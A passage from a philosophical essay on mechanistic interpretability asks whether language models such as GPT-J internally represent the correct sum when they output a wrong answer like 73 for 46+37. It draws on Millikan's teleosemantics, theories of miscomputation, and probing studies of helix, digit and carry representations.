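Here A is the strength of the wave and s is the steepness of the slope. The wave gives 83 a lead of A(1 − cos 36°), or about 0.19A, over 73, and the slope reduces that lead by 10s. If s is greater than 0.019A, the model answers 73, but it also gets all other sums wrong, because the lead and the reduction are the same for every sum. If s is smaller, it makes no such errors. Something must vary between sums for the model to get only some of them wrong. The slope also favors smaller numbers, so it can't explain the answers that are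 ten too high, which make up more than a quarter of the wrong numbers.

That variation could lie in the sum state. Suppose the state's angle on the circle of period 100 is normally distributed around the correct angle, and the later layers read it perfectly apart from a slight slope. Without the slope, the answer becomes 73 if the state is off by more than 18 degrees one way, and 93 if it is off by more than 18 degrees the other way. The slope moves both limits in the same direction. If wrong numbers make up a tenth of all answers, a typical error of about 10 degrees in the state and a slope that moves the limits by about one degree would reproduce the reported shares of answers ten too low and ten too high. The calculation would be the same if the state were exact and the reading were typically off by 10 degrees. The slope therefore accounts for the imbalance between the two kinds of error,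 but doesn't show whether most of each error comes from the state or the reading.

The slope also doesn't explain why errors are more common with large operands. A straight line gives 73 the same advantage over 83 as it gives 163 over 173. Only a steeper line or weaker waves would make errors of ten more common for large sums, and either could reflect a less precise sum state.

The patching experiments cannot show whether GPT-J represents the sum correctly when it answers wrongly, because they cover only sums it gets right. For the operands, however, Kantamneni and Tegmark projected the model's actual states onto the helix and plotted where each number fell. Applying the same projection to the failed sums, at the last token after layer 18, would be a direct test. If GPT-J answers 73 to "46+37=", a projected state near 298.8 degrees on the largest circle (the angle for 83) would mean that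 the middle layers computed the sum correctly, while one near 262.8 degrees (the angle for 73) would mean that they did not.

### A true signal and a failed response

The reading view also includes the philosophical claim that the sum state can be correct even when the answer produced from it is wrong. Millikan's theory supports this claim, even though, on that theory, a state's content depends in large part on its consumers.

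The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the theory with beavers, which slap the water with their tails to warn others of danger, and the others dive for cover. Suppose a wolf is on the bank, and one young beaver hears the slap but stays on the surface. The slap was true, and the young beaver failed to respond correctly. Its response cannot change what the slap represents, because that depends on the past occasions that explain why beavers respond to slaps at all.

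In the same way, the state at the place for 83 on the helix represents 83 if its correspondence to 83 explains how the later layers came to produce right answers during training. It still represents 83 even when the later layers produce 73 from it on one occasion.

This still leaves the question of what makes the normal response normal. *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Millikan, 1990) addresses it using Saul Kripke's puzzle about addition. Kripke defines a function, "quus", that gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has behaved consistently with both rules. The person's dispositions can't settle which rule they are following, because people are disposed to make mistakes. Likewise, if the later layers' rule were whatever they do, printing 73 after "46+37=" would follow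 the rule and would not be a misreading.

Millikan replies that following a rule can be a mechanism's purpose, and that this purpose depends on what the mechanism did in the past that explains why it spread. Male hoverflies chase passing females by following a rule about the moving image on the retina. The male turns by the image's angle minus a tenth of its angular velocity, plus or minus 180 degrees, and so intercepts the female. He applies the same rule to pebbles and distant birds.

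In the example, a chase can fail in two ways. The male can follow his rule exactly but chase a pebble, or he can see a real female and break the rule by turning by the wrong angle. Later layers that print 73 from the state for 73 are like the male that chases the pebble. Only layers that print 73 from the state for 83 have misread the state, like the male that turns by the wrong angle.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Millikan rejects the view, which many interpreters attribute to her, that consumers alone fix content. The producer's role matters for an objection that critics have raised about frogs. A frog's signal for food leads to a good meal only if the fly is free of infection and no crow is standing by, so the signal might seem to represent all of that. Millikan answers that the frog's visual system is not sensitive to infections or crows, and so cannot have the function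 of signalling their absence. Similarly, the sum state leads to the right answer only if nothing disturbs the later layers. The middle layers have no information about what will happen there, so the state represents 83 and not "83, provided that the reading goes well".

### Miscomputation without misrepresentation

The fault that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe resembles what philosophers of computation call miscomputation. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, reviews Gualtiero Piccinini's account, on which a system miscomputes when it fails to follow every step of the procedure it is supposed to follow. In Piccinini's theory, a logic gate that performs NAND when it should perform AND has miscomputed, whether or not its voltages represent anything.

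Misrepresentation can also occur without miscomputation. Charles Babbage recalled being asked twice whether his machine would give the right answers if people put in the wrong figures. A machine that receives 64 instead of 46 and correctly adds 37 will print 101. A language model makes the same kind of error when it misrepresents one operand but adds it correctly to the other.

Dewhurst nevertheless denies that anything miscomputes. Dewhurst considers a gate whose sensitivity has drifted so that it now performs OR instead of AND. The gate responds to its inputs exactly as its present structure dictates, so in Dewhurst's view it computes OR correctly, and the fault is in the hardware rather than the computing. Dewhurst likewise treats bad programming as the programmer's fault. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, distinguish errors of functioning from errors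 of design, and similarly argue that badly designed software may work correctly for the design it actually has.

GPT-J's mistakes look like errors of design in this sense. Its weights are the same when it answers "50+33=" as when it answers "46+37=", and no component breaks in between. By Dewhurst's reasoning, the later layers output 73 because training built them to do so in such a case, and they compute without fault. This does not support the vehicle view, though, because the middle layers also follow their weights. If following the weights ruled out fault, no part of the model could ever be at fault. It would still make sense to ask which part training left defective.

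*How to Explain Miscomputation* (Tucker, 2018) offers a way to ask that question. It separates a system's actual function, which is what the system computes given its internal structure, from its proper function, which is what it should compute given its history or its designer's aims. A system miscomputes when the two differ, even if the cause is a mistake in the design. Tucker holds that a system must still be computing to miscompute, so a device with a dead battery does not miscompute. To show that GPT-J's later layers miscompute, one must therefore establish both what they actually compute from a given sum state and what they should compute. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe much of what these layers compute for the sums that GPT-J gets right, but for the sums it gets wrong, they describe the output without having measured the input.

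Dewhurst notes that a semantic account of computation, on which computing means manipulating representations, might count some misrepresentations as miscomputations. On that account, if the middle layers build the state for 73 by mistake, the error is both a misrepresentation and a miscomputation. A reading failure is still different, because the faulty step starts from a correct state.

### Where reading begins

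This view assumes a boundary between the state that represents the sum and the parts of the model that read it. A transformer does not supply one, because all its layers read from and write to the same residual stream. Layer 20 reads what layer 18 wrote, and layer 22 reads what layer 20 wrote, so layer 20 could be reading the sum state or helping to produce what the final layer uses.

The split that Kantamneni and Tegmark found at layer 19, between producing the sum and reading it, is a matter of degree. About a sixth of the 693 neurons with the largest direct effects are in layer 18 or earlier, so some producers also affect the logits directly. The five late attention heads that read the finished sum also write the helix code for it again. If one of those heads wrote the code for 73 when that was not the sum, a reader would have produced a false state.

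Producer and consumer are best understood as roles a component has in relation to a particular state. A monkey that hears a leopard call, runs up a tree and calls out in turn is a consumer of one call and the producer of another. Likewise, layer 20 can be a consumer of the state after layer 18 and a producer of the state after layer 20. On this understanding, the reading view claims only that the state after layer 18 represents the right sum and that the model goes wrong later.

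Whether the error lies entirely outside the helix code depends on what happens after layer 18. The later layers cannot erase the sum state, but they can cancel part of it by adding a vector that points the other way. If they turned the code for 83 into the code for 73, the model would still contain a false state in the helix code, but at a later layer. If they raised the logit of 73 by some other means, the code for 83 would remain intact. The output of the later MLPs fits the helix formula less well than that of the middle ones, which suggests that much of what they add is not in the helix code. But this measurement also comes from sums that GPT-J gets right.

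The reading view also has to explain how a reading failure could affect one prompt but not another with the same sum. The later layers are deterministic, so if 50 + 33 and 46 + 37 produced identical streams at the last token, the model would answer both with 83 or both with 73. A reading failure that affects only 46 + 37 therefore requires some difference between the two streams. One candidate is the operand states, which GPT-J's attention heads copy to the last token. Its late neurons depend mainly, though not entirely, on the sum, so traces of 46 and 37 might shift the later layers' output towards 73 where traces of 50 and 33 would not.

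There are 84 ordered pairs of numbers between 0 and 99 that sum to 83, so researchers can check which of them GPT-J gets wrong. If it missed all 84 and the state after layer 18 was in its proper place each time, the later layers would have a general fault in reading that state. If it missed only a few, the cause would be either interference from the operands or a sum state that had strayed. A stray state raises the question of how much deviation the later layers should tolerate, since they cannot reasonably be blamed for failing to read a state they could never have read. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* allows for this case. A device working under abnormal conditions can make a malformed product that cannot do its job, although it still has that job. A sum state that has strayed 25 degrees towards 73 is such a product, and the fault lies in the layers that made it.

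### A code that its readers confuse

A critic can object that the reading view attributes more precision to the sum state than any part of the model uses. On Shea's theory, a structural correspondence fixes content only if the system exploits it. If the later layers often respond to the state for 83 as they would to the state for 73, they do not fully exploit the difference between the two, so the state would not represent 83 as opposed to 73.

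The natural reply is that the later layers can misread the sum occasionally only if they normally read it correctly. Errors of ten make up 73.6 per cent of GPT-J's wrong numbers. Even if that share held for all its wrong answers, these errors would affect only about one sum in seven, so the later layers evidently tell 73 from 83 most of the time. Millikan's theory requires even less, because a consumer needs to have succeeded only often enough for the pairing to explain why it exists.

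The reply is weaker for large operands, where GPT-J fails more often. If the later layers seldom recovered the right tens digit in some part of the range, that part would have no normal reading for the errors to depart from. A defender of the reading view could then appeal to the general rule that pairs states with numbers, as Millikan does for a bee dance at an angle no bee has used before.

But the later layers must also follow the general rule. Shea quotes Millikan's condition that transformations of a representation correspond one to one to transformations of what it represents, and that each transformed representation depends for its normal success on the transformed fact. In the helix code, rotating the sum state by 36 degrees on the circle of period 100 and moving it ten units along the linear term should correspond to adding ten. Researchers could make this change after layer 18 and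 test whether the answer moves from 83 to 93. If answers across the whole range usually shifted by ten, the later layers would be using the tens, and their errors would be exceptions to a rule they usually follow. If the answers shifted only sometimes, the state would represent something less exact than 83, perhaps a number that ends in 3 and is near the eighties.

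## The view that the features represent something other than exact numbers

Both the vehicle view and the reading view assume that the helix code represents exact numbers. If it represents something looser, such as "a number that ends in 3 and is near the eighties", the same state would be true whether the sum was 83 or 93. GPT-J could then answer 73 to "46+37=" without containing a false state, and without its later layers misreading a true one.

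Experiments on several models suggest four other things that the code might represent. Each gives a different account of the answer 73:

| What the code represents | The state behind the answer 73 | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remainders and a rough size | A number that ends in 3 and is around 80 | The state fits both 73 and 83, and the model settled on 73 |
| Decimal digits | A 7 in the tens column and a 3 in the units column | The tens digit is false |
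| An approximate quantity | About 80 | The model turned a rough quantity into the wrong exact answer |
| No number at all | Many neurons, each of which favours some set of answers | The neurons that favour 83 raised its logit too little |

### Remainders and a rough size

The best evidence for this content comes from *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, which traces how GPT-2-XL, after further training on addition, completes "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:" with 108. The researchers used the logit lens to see how each component affects the logits of possible answers. Some components raise the logits of all the numbers near 108, which the researchers call approximation. Others raise the logits of all the numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a given number, which they call classification. For instance, the MLP in layer 33 raises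 the logits of even numbers. Approximation seems to come first, since between layers 20 and 30 the model's provisional answer was seldom exactly right but often within 10 of the correct sum.

The researchers then removed either the slow waves or the fast waves (those with periods of about ten or less) from different parts of the model. Without any waves removed, the model got 99.7 per cent of the sums right.

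| Waves removed from | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Removing the slow waves from the attention heads or the fast waves from the MLPs has little effect, but removing either kind from both parts ruins the model's accuracy. The slowest wave in the logits, which has a period of 520, raises the scores of numbers near the correct answer, 108, but does not peak exactly there. The faster waves separate these numbers. For this prompt, adding the five strongest waves was enough to make 108 the highest point.

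Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic, splits addition in a similar way. When it adds 36 and 59, some of its features (directions in its activations that respond to a recognisable property) encode the last digits, 6 and 9, and activate a feature for sums that end in 5. Others encode rough sizes and activate a feature for sums near 92. Together they favour 95. The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active outside arithmetic, such as when the model predicts the year in a citation of a journal's volume 36. That year is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing the feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, which is good evidence that the feature represents only a last digit.

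This arrangement produces errors of ten. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. If the rough estimate had been 89, the closest would have been 85, and the answer would have been ten too low.

Whether an estimate of "near 89" is false when the sum is 95 depends on how much "near" allows. If it allows anything within ten, the estimate is true, and the model gets the sum wrong although none of its states is false. But that estimate would be too loose for the later steps, which can pick the right number ending in 5 only if the estimate is within five of the sum. On a theory like Millikan's, which ties content to what consumers need in order to succeed, "near 89" should therefore mean "between 84 and 94". That is false of 95, so the error is still a misrepresentation, though only of the sum's size.

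The proposal also requires that later layers can read the remainders. A strong wave of period 10 in the embeddings does not guarantee this, as *Convergent Evolution* proves with a made-up code that places each number on a line:

code(n) = A · (last digit of n) + B · (n without its last digit)

With A = 5 and B = 0.03, the number 83 lies at 15.24, 93 at 15.27 and 84 at 20.24. Numbers with the same last digit form a tight group, and a linear classifier can easily tell the groups apart. With A = 5 and B = 31, 83 lies at 263, 84 at 268 and 93 at 294. The last digits now repeat along the line, so no linear classifier can identify them much better than chance. The wave of period 10 is equally strong in both cases.

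Real models pass this test for some remainders and fail it for others. *Convergent Evolution* reports results from linear probes on the number embeddings of eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. The probes recovered remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in all eight. Remainders on division by 7 were at or near chance in every model except DeepSeek-V3, the largest, where the probe scored 84 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect).

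The same probes also suggest that a model's representation of size need not be approximate. They recovered the last two digits of numbers up to six digits long (the remainder on division by 100) from the middle layers of Llama-3-8B with a score of 98.5. A state that contains those digits distinguishes 73 from 83. However, the model had read these numbers rather than computed them, and the last token of a long number often contains its last two digits, so the result doesn't show that the model represents sums as exactly.

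### Decimal digits

Levy and Geva argue that models represent each digit of a number separately. They trained one probe per digit to map a model's state for a number to a point on a circle with ten positions. They used 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 for training and the other 200 for testing. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right for 91 per cent of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. For most other bases, the probes' accuracy did not exceed 20 per cent.

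A probe that placed whole numbers on a single circle with 2,000 positions got fewer than 1 per cent right. Levy and Geva take this as a sign that the models don't represent the value directly in a usable form. But neighbouring positions on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, and the helix code doesn't depend on a single circle. A probe by Kadlčík and colleagues that combined many waves recovered exact numbers from embeddings almost perfectly. The one-circle probe's failure is therefore evidence only against a single-circle code for exact numbers.

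The digit code and the helix code differ in how they place the tens. In a digit code, the numbers from 80 to 89 all share one point on the tens circle, 36 degrees from the point shared by 70 to 79. On the helix's circle of period 100, 79 and 80 are only 3.6 degrees apart, while 80 and 89 are 32.4 degrees apart. An experiment on GPT-J favours the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a circle of period 100 to the states of all the numbers below 100 that do not end in 3, then projected the remaining ten numbers onto it. Each landed roughly where it would fall on a smooth circle, with 93 between 89 and 95. In a pure digit code, 93 would have shared a point with 95. The evidence is not decisive, because a regression fitted to a smooth circle can blend a stepped tens circle with information about the units.

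Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the digit circles. They gave it prompts such as "375+0=" and reversed the state along the two directions of one digit's probe, which should add 5 to that digit and drop any carry. Reversing the tens digit of 375, for example, should give 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10 per cent of cases for the tens digit and 15 per cent for the units and hundreds digits. In about half of the cases, the answer differed from the intended number by less than one step in the altered digit. A comparable intervention based on a straight line succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

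The digit circles clearly have some effect on the answer, but this experiment can't separate their effect from the helix's. Half a turn on a circle of period 100 shifts the number by 50, which changes the last two digits from 75 to 25, just as adding 5 to the tens digit does. A better test would look at the edge of a decade. Later layers are using a smooth code if they treat the states for 79 and 80 as neighbours, and digits if they treat those for 80 and 89 as alike.

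The answer 73 is still an error if the features represent digits. The state represents a 7 in the tens column where there should be an 8, so it is false, and defenders of the vehicle view can accept that with a small change of wording. But the error would likely have a different cause, because a digit code needs some signal, either yes-or-no or continuous, to pass the carry from the units to the tens. So 46 + 37, which requires a carry, should be harder than 41 + 42. Missed carries probably don't explain most of GPT-J's answers that are ten too low, which is evidence against a digit code in that model.

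A more radical proposal is that the states represent written numerals, the characters "8" and "3", and not quantities. Levy and Geva's own results make this unlikely for Llama 3 8B. They took probes trained only on numbers written in digits and applied them to the words "zero" to "fifty". The probes identified 68.6 per cent of the words correctly at the best layer. The word "twenty-two" doesn't contain the character "2", so the probes must have picked up something the two notations share.

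Notation still shapes the code. In *Convergent Evolution*, small transformers learned six-digit addition in different bases. Probes could read remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 from the embeddings of models trained in base 10, and remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15 from those of models trained in base 15. In base 16, a power of a single prime, the probes did no better than chance. A quantity is the same in every base, so the periods of the code reflect how people write numbers. This doesn't show that the code represents writing, since the numeral "83" also depends on base 10 and stands for a number.

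### Approximate quantities

The line-addition test on GPT-J is the best guide to what a rough quantity can do. Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers by adding their positions on a fitted line and got fewer than 20 per cent of the sums below 100 right. They counted a sum as right if the resulting point was closer to the correct answer's position than to any other number's.

The line adds poorly despite its R² of 0.997 because its errors are larger than the gap between consecutive whole numbers. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a variance of about 833. The line leaves 0.3 per cent of that unexplained, or 2.5, so it typically misplaces a number by about 1.6. If the errors of two operands are independent and roughly normal, the sum of the operands is typically off by 2.2. It then falls within half a unit of the right answer only about 18 per cent of the time, which agrees with the test result.

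The same line would be accurate enough to give the sum's rough size. If another part of the state supplied the last digit exactly, the line would only have to be within five of the sum, which it is about 97 per cent of the time. An error of 2.2 is also close to the imprecision that would reproduce GPT-J's errors of ten, which is about 10 degrees on the largest circle, or 2.8 numbers. The calculation uses operand states from the start of the model, so it can't show how precise the sum state is. But it does show that a state much too rough to represent an exact sum alone can still be precise enough to give one when combined with an exact last digit.

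If the whole state represented only an approximate quantity, wrong answers should cluster around the right one. The GPT-2-XL model that was trained on addition without pretraining on ordinary text made such errors and was often off by one. But most of GPT-J's wrong answers are off by exactly ten.

Comparing numbers gives a similar result. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger, using pairs below 1,000 that differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. If the model represented only approximate size, it would make the most errors when the units differed, because those numbers are closest, and almost none when the hundreds differed. Its error rate was 6 per cent when the units differed, 3 per cent for the tens and 8 per cent for the hundreds.

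Philosophers and psychologists have a related dispute about the approximate number sense, the ability of infants and many animals to judge quantities without counting. Six-month-old infants can tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12, and in general their success depends on the ratio between the quantities. When an infant sees 8 dots, its internal state might represent an exact number inaccurately, like a thermometer that reads 21 degrees in a room at 20. Or the state might accurately represent something imprecise, such as "about eight". In the second case, confusing 8 with 9 involves no false representation, because both are about eight.

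The infant's discriminations alone can't settle this, since both descriptions predict them. The imprecise description is attractive because nothing the infant does with the state seems to depend on the difference between 8 and 9. GPT-J's answers do depend on such differences. It prints 83 rather than 82 or 84 after "46+37=", and it gets four fifths of such sums exactly right. Anyone who holds that its sum state means "about 83" has to explain where the exact answer comes from.

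### Many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, propose that language models' arithmetic ability comes from a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, each of which a single neuron applies to some of the problems. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, focusing on Llama3-8B. In that model, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, roughly 1.5 per cent of the layer's neurons, were enough for high performance.

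Their running example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a property of one operand, such as whether it is even, and often pass information to later layers instead of raising the logits of answers directly. No single neuron raises the logit of 158 by much, but many small increases together make it the highest.

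To test this account, the researchers listed types of rule and assigned a neuron to a type if the problems that activated it overlapped enough with those the rule covers. This classified 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the problems its rule covers by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, and reduced it less on other problems. Switching off neurons whose rules applied to a given problem harmed performance on it far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply.

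On this account, GPT-J has no state whose function is to represent the sum, only neurons that raise logits, so it is a mistake to ask whether its state represents 83 or 73. To find the cause of errors, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. More neurons were applicable to the problems it got wrong, so a shortage of rules was not the cause. But on average those neurons raised the right answer's logit slightly less, and the researchers conclude that weak promotion of the right answer is the main reason the model fails.

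The measure ignores what each neuron adds to the logits of competing answers. A model outputs 73 rather than 83 when 73 has the higher logit. Rules such as "the sum is odd" and "the sum ends in 3" raise both logits equally, and only rules about size can separate them. A more informative measure would subtract what each neuron adds to the logit of 73 from what it adds to the logit of 83. It would also show whether errors of ten come from the size rules, as the other evidence suggests.

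The bag of heuristics and the helix code may also be two descriptions of one mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons vary periodically with a, b and a + b. A neuron turns a periodic input into a rule by becoming active only when the input is high enough. Suppose a neuron's input follows the cosine of the angle between the sum and 83 on the circle of period 100, and the neuron is active when the cosine is above 0.9. For sums below 100, it will be active from 76 to 90, which is a rule about a range. A neuron with the same threshold on the circle of period 10 will be active only for sums that end in 3, so both neurons will be active only when the sum is 83.

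If the rules arise that way, the neurons use a code for numbers, and their existence is no argument against it. The account would remove the question of what the sum state represents only if the rules were separate from any such code. The evidence from GPT-J suggests they are not, because the model kept most of its performance when waves with the helix's four periods replaced the neurons' inputs.

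The evidence from Llama is less clear. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some of the activation patterns Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B are unlike those in GPT-J. Feucht and colleagues found 28 adding neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, grouped by period, which look more organised than a bag of heuristics. But their finding concerns one step in adding fairly small numbers, while the bag-of-heuristics account covers four operations with results up to 1,000.

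A model that adds by separate rules could still misrepresent numbers. Nikankin and colleagues mention a neuron that is active for most problems with an even first operand but might stay inactive for 226 − 68. If the neuron's function is to mark even numbers, its inactivity there is an error. A critic could say instead that it marks an irregular set of numbers that excludes 226, in which case there is no error. The matching procedure allows either description, because a neuron counts as following a rule if its overlap with the rule is above 60 per cent. The researchers also chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people would recognise, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

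### How far content can be weakened

The critic's move works against any claim of misrepresentation, because one can always describe the content of a seemingly false state more loosely until the state is true. The state for 73 at the end of "46+37=" is false if it represents 73, but true if it represents "a number that ends in 3", "an odd number" or just "a number". If an account of representation always allows this, no state is ever wrong, and the account can no longer explain errors as misrepresentation.

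Weakening the content in this way differs from proposing that the state means "73, or 83 if the operands are 46 and 37". That content is contrived to fit the mistakes, and simplicity is reason enough to reject it. But "ends in 3" is simple, and it is probably the correct content for one of the circles, so something other than simplicity has to limit the weakening.

Content loose enough to be true when the model fails must also explain its correct answers, and it explains few of them. Suppose the state left two candidates open, such as 73 and 83, and nothing in the state or elsewhere in the model favoured either one. The later layers would then be right half the time, but GPT-J is right 80.5 per cent of the time. If some sums had exact states and the rest had two equally good candidates, at least 61 per cent would need exact states to reach that figure. The share would have to be larger if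 the inexact states left three or four candidates open.

A defender of loose content can reply that the candidates need not be equally good. For 46 + 37, the state might represent a probability distribution with most of the weight on 83 and some on 73 and 93. This fits the finding that small models tend to be less confident in their wrong answers. A probability is not false just because a less likely outcome occurs, so one wrong answer would not show that the state was wrong. One would have to check whether sums to which the model gives an 80 per cent chance are right about 80 per cent of the time. Whether that is the right standard depends on whether the model is supposed to add or to predict the next token. But even on this view the state should give 83 the most weight, so if most of the weight falls on 73, there is still an error to explain.

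The other limit is that a weaker content should predict something besides the absence of error, and each of the four candidates does. If the state represents remainders and a rough size, changing the fast waves should change only the last digit of the answer, and changing the slow ones should move it by tens. The experiment that turned 1995 into 1998 in Claude 3.5 Haiku had the first result. A digit code predicts a jump between 79 and 80, and trouble with carries. An approximate quantity predicts errors of one or two that grow with the numbers. A set of separate rules predicts that rotating the whole sum state would disturb different neurons in unrelated ways, whereas a code for numbers predicts an orderly shift in the answer. When a prediction fails, as the one about approximate quantities does for GPT-J, the looser content is not justified merely because it would make the state true.

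### Partial contents in an exact whole

There is strong evidence that the features represent remainders and a rough size, and also that models use the helix code to give exact answers. These findings are compatible if each part of the code represents partial information about a number and the whole code represents the exact number. An ordinary clock works this way. The minute hand shows how many minutes past the hour it is but not which hour, and the hour hand shows the approximate time of day. Together they show an exact time, such as 4:55. If the hour hand slips forward by an hour, the clock shows 5:55, which is wrong by exactly one hour although the minute hand is still correct.

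In the same way, the parts of the helix together pick out an exact number, though none of them represents one alone. For 83, the circle of period 2 indicates that the number is odd, and the circle of period 5 indicates that it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only numbers ending in 3 satisfy both conditions, so the circle of period 10 just confirms the last digit. The circle of period 100 needs to be accurate only to within 18 degrees, or five numbers, to distinguish 83 from 73 and 93. The linear term can then exclude 183.

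On this view, a state at the place for 73 correctly represents the parity and last digit of the sum in its small circles, but misrepresents the sum's size in its largest circle and linear term. The state as a whole falsely represents the sum as 73. This account explains the sizes and last digits of wrong answers more easily than the view that the state just represents a wrong number, because the parts can fail separately.

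The two hands of a clock jointly represent a time because people read them together, whereas the minute hand of one clock and the hour hand of another don't. A model's output likewise depends on the parts jointly, because their contributions to each answer's logit add up and the answer with the highest total wins. In the filtering experiments, GPT-2-XL got 99.7 per cent of the sums right with both slow and fast waves, 5.9 per cent without slow waves in either the attention heads or the MLPs, and 27.1 per cent without fast waves. On Shea's theory, content has to explain success at the task, and neither the slow waves nor the fast waves can explain exact addition by themselves.

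A critic could still argue that the exact number is represented only in the logits, where the parts combine, and that the earlier sum state has no content beyond its parts. For GPT-J, this depends on whether anything before the output uses the parts jointly. Some later-layer neurons may do so, since a neuron's input can contain waves of several periods at once. If each of these neurons responded to only one period, the sum state would still determine a number, but no part of the model would use it as one before the output.

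The size component may also be precise enough for some sums and not for others. GPT-J makes more mistakes with large operands. If the position on its largest circle is usually off by only a few numbers when the sum is 40, the whole state represents 40 and is false when it lands at the place for 30. If the position is off by ten or more about half the time when the sum is 170, the state for such sums represents a definite last digit but only a rough size. An answer of 160 for 170 would then be a poor guess from an accurate but imprecise state, while an answer of 30 for 40 would be a misrepresentation, even though the same model uses the same code for both sums.

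## Whether the right answer is still inside when the wrong one comes out

If GPT-J completes "46+37=" with 73, the three views disagree about whether its internal state just before the answer represented 83, represented 73, or was too imprecise to distinguish the two.

Kantamneni and Tegmark inferred a reading failure from the pattern of GPT-J's outputs. Other researchers gathered more direct evidence by probing the internal states of other models during failed sums. Most of those models write their answers one digit at a time, so the evidence applies only indirectly to GPT-J.

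### Probes that find the true digit

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, on sums of two three-digit numbers with answers below 1,000. Gemma splits numbers into digits, so at the equals sign it predicts only the first digit of the answer. It got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, about 1 per cent, and the first digit was wrong in all but one of these. The model's internal state at the equals sign is therefore the right place to look for the cause.

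The researchers picked 800 sums, about half of which the model had got wrong. At every layer, they trained some probes to predict the digit the model would print and others to predict the correct digit. A linear probe, which places the digits along a line, failed at every layer. A circular probe, which projects the model's hidden state onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle, did about as well as logistic regression and a small neural network. In the last few layers, these three designs recovered the printed digit about 92 per cent of the time and the correct digit more than 90 per cent of the time.

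In this sample, a probe that repeated the model's answer would find the correct digit only about half the time. A probe that is right more than 90 per cent of the time overall must therefore find the correct digit in at least 80 per cent of the sums the model got wrong.

A probe might find the correct answer by doing the addition itself. To check, Sun and colleagues trained probes to read the operands at layer 5. These recovered each digit with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy, yet probes for the correct answer did well only much later in the model. If the probes could add, they should have succeeded as soon as the operands were readable. The researchers conclude that the probes don't do the sum, but they don't claim that the model contains a clean representation of the answer. They think it more plausible that the probes refine partial, noisy information about it.

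The check doesn't rule out that the probe does a smaller part of the addition itself. To find the first digit of 147 + 255, a probe in a late layer needs only the sum of the hundreds column, which is 3, and the carry, which is 1. If the model has computed both but not combined them, a probe could add them. The circular probe has only two weight vectors, though, so it can do little more than read off an angle.

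The choice of sums may also have helped the probes. Baeumel and colleagues found that models that write single digits tend to get the first digit wrong when the next column sums to 9. Suppose all of Gemma's errors were of this kind. The tens column sums to 9 in about a tenth of all sums, and Gemma would be getting about a tenth of those wrong. In the sample of 800, the tens column would then sum to 9 in all 400 of the sums Gemma got wrong, but in only about 36 of the 400 it got right. A probe that detected this could pick the other possible digit whenever the column summed to 9, and Gemma's own digit otherwise. It would be right about 95 per cent of the time, even if nothing in the state showed whether a carry was due.

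A probe could also find the correct answer by predicting when the model is wrong and correcting its answer. That takes a more complicated rule than reading an angle, so the circular probe's success counts against this explanation. A cleaner test would use only sums whose tens digits add up to 9, with the model answering half of them correctly and half incorrectly. If a probe still found the correct digit, the hidden state would have to contain the carry.

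### A carry that the model rounds

Wen and colleagues propose how a nearly correct signal could produce a wrong digit. They gave Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model from Alibaba, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model got 86.26 per cent of the digits right but only 28.1 per cent of the whole sums. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so none of the states they examined came after an earlier mistake.

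With three numbers to add, the carry into a column can be 0, 1 or 2. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model estimates it as a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. Wen and colleagues assume that the model works with Φ plus some random noise, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and that it then rounds down correctly. The chance of a wrong carry is approximately

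P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the fractional part of Φ, and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The term with δ covers missed carries, and the term with 1 − δ covers false ones.

In 541 + 132 + 223 = 896, the hundreds column adds up to 8, the tens column to 9 and the units column to 6. The carry potential for the hundreds column is 0.9 + 0.06 = 0.96, so no carry is due. Noise of 0.04 or more would push the model's estimate to 1 and produce a false carry, making the answer begin with 9. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, that takes only 0.8 standard deviations, which happens about 21 per cent of the time. If the carry potential were 0.50, a false carry would take ten standard deviations, which practically never happens.

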